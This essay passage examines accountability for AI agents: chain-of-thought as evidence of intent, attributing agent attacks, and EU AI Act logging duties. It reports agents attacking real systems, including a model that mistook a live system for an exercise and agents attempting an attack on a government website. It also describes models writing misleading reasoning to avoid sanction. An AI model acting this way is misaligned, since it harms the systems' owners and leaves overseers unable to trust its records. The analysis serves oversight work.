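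Slavkovik and colleagues describe a violation as unintentional when the agent did not know of the norm. Mythos 5 apparently knew that attacking real systems was wrong but was mistaken about whether this system was real. Their paper also discusses excuses based on the limits of an agent's knowledge, and these fit this case better.

Most of the evidence about intention comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. This is useful because the model wrote it before anyone asked it to justify its actions, but it isn't a record of those actions. A model may write that it will delete a file and never do so, or try and fail. It may take a step without mentioning it. It may also be wrong about the effects of its actions, as Mythos 5 was when it mistook the automated scanners installing its package for part of the exercise. To establish what happened, a monitor needs the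 tool calls, the replies and preferably a record from the system the model acted on.

Written reasoning does not prove what a model intended either. The model may leave out a consideration that influenced it, and if it expects somebody to read its reasoning, it has the same incentive as the agent with the log file to make the record look better. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that agents can give reasons for violating a norm, but an agent trying to avoid a sanction will prefer to present a direct violation as a justified exception.

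Different people may also hold the records of who acted and the records of what happened. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, identified agents that appeared to come from OpenAI and had unsuccessfully tried a crude attack on the US Department of Education's website. It also found unusual activity on other government sites but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI, Mediafax reports. These findings are enough to establish that somebody broke a norm that applies to everyone, but to hold a developer responsible, an investigator would have to match the activity with the developer's transcripts.

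### What European law requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for recruitment or assessing creditworthiness, so whether the requirement covers an agent depends mainly on how it is used.

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitoring it after sale, and to monitoring its operation.
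- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs for a suitable period of at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires the same minimum of deployers, the organisations that use the system.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them.

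None of the three articles requires a complete record of an agent's actions. Article 12 covers only relevant events, and the duty to keep logs applies only to logs under the provider's or deployer's control, which leaves out most of what happens on other people's servers. A company could therefore comply fully and still have a log in which a missing entry doesn't show that the action never happened. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the start and end of every use.

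The six-month minimum is also shorter than some of the delays in 2026. It would have been long enough to find the Medicare access in August and the April break-ins in July. But when OpenAI told the Australian inquiry in October that it was reviewing tests back to November 2025, the oldest records were about 11 months old. The Act would probably not have required OpenAI to keep those records at all, because it generally exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market.
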